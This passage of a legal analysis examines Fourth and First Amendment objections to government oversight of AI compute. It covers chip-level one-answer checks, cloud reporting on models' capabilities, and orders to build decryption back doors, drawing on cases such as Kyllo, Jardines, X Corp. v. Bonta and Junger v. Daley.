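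Courts also consider what a device can reveal. In Caballes, the Court distinguished the thermal imager in Kyllo because the imager could also detect lawful activity, such as when someone took a bath. Similarly, the railroads in Skinner wanted to know only about drugs and alcohol, but the Court treated their urine tests as searches partly because a sample could also show that a worker was pregnant or diabetic. A stream of power readings is like the urine sample, since it would show when a developer was busy, when its chips were idle and how long each run lasted. The one-answer argument is therefore much stronger if the chip does the calculation itself and officials never receive the readings.

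How often a chip answers matters for the same reason. Quarterly answers would total four a year, while answers every minute would total more than half a million and together form a running record of the developer's training.

The privacy argument fails if officials physically intrude to install a sensor. In Florida v. Jardines (2013), police brought a drug dog onto a man's front porch. The Court held that this was a search because the officers had entered the area around his home to gather evidence, even though the dog could detect only drugs. Clamping a probe to a chip inside a locked data hall without the owner's consent would likewise be a search. A check that the manufacturer built in before the sale would avoid that problem, as the beeper in Karo's can did.

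In Chatrie, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", which would defeat a claim that a check was harmless because it happened to find nothing. A true one-answer check is different, because its design fixes in advance how much it can reveal. But Justice Gorsuch, who thought the government conducted a search when it made Google go through Chatrie's data, might also call it a search if a mandatory program read a customer's files and reported one word.

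The data center cases are easier than Kyllo and Jardines in one respect, since both of those involved homes, where the Court protects even trivial details. A judge who decided that a one-answer check was a search could still find it reasonable because it revealed so little. The technology is less developed than the legal theory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the broader design for chips that could prove a customer had not performed certain operations is still at an early stage.

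### Reports as compelled speech

Cloud companies could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The most lenient test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), in which Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because it concerned purely factual and uncontroversial information and was reasonably related to preventing deception. Several appeals courts have since accepted government purposes other than preventing deception.

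Lu expects reports of names, dates and amounts of compute to pass this test easily. A report on whether a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks is less likely to pass. The cloud company would have to decide which uses were malicious and guess what the model could do, possibly without being able to see it. Lu argues that a court might treat such a report as an opinion and apply a stricter test.

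Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 support that argument. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports would make companies express views on controversial subjects. It applied the strictest test instead of Zauderer and found that California would probably lose. In NetChoice v. Bonta, the court blocked a requirement that websites assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The judges thought the First Amendment still applied even though, as California pointed out, the assessments would stay confidential.

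The government would reply that both laws concerned what people say online, and that the court feared companies would suppress lawful speech to please the state. An estimate of a model's ability to write malicious code raises less of that danger. Companies also routinely give regulators their judgments, as when drug makers assess side effects. In Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that confidential reports of its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission were compelled speech. Those reports contained only facts, though, so the case does not fully answer the objection to forced opinions.

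Commerce could avoid most of the problem by asking for the results of a specified test instead of a prediction. It would also make more sense to ask the developer than the cloud company, which has no sound basis for any answer if it cannot see the model.

### Orders to write decryption tools

A government that wanted content from a confidential system might order the cloud company to build a way to access it. Apple faced a similar order in 2016, when a judge told it to help the FBI bypass the security features of an iPhone that a gunman had used. Apple argued, among other things, that making its engineers write code against its own principles was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone by another method before the courts resolved the question.

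Lu thinks Apple's argument would be stronger for cloud companies. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Cloud companies have also publicly promised privacy, and Microsoft states that it builds no back doors for governments. Lu argues that an order to build one would force a company to replace its own position on privacy with the government's. The order would then have to meet the strictest test, and it would probably fail because it would expose every customer to find a few dangerous ones.

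The weakness in this argument is that code also controls how products work. Junger was a professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, whereas an order to alter a cloud system would regulate a product. Courts often treat such functional code differently, and governments regularly regulate product design without treating it as speech. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them, but carriers do not have to decrypt messages unless they provided the encryption and can undo it. Congress therefore did not go as far as the order Lu describes, and a cloud company without the keys could argue that the same limit should apply to it.

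A court would probably worry more about how many customers a back door would expose than about the company's freedom of speech. Congress could also get the same result without ordering anyone to write code, by forbidding cloud companies to offer confidential computing for training runs above a certain size. That would remove most of the First Amendment claim, but the customer would still have its Fourth Amendment claim if officials then tried to read the files.
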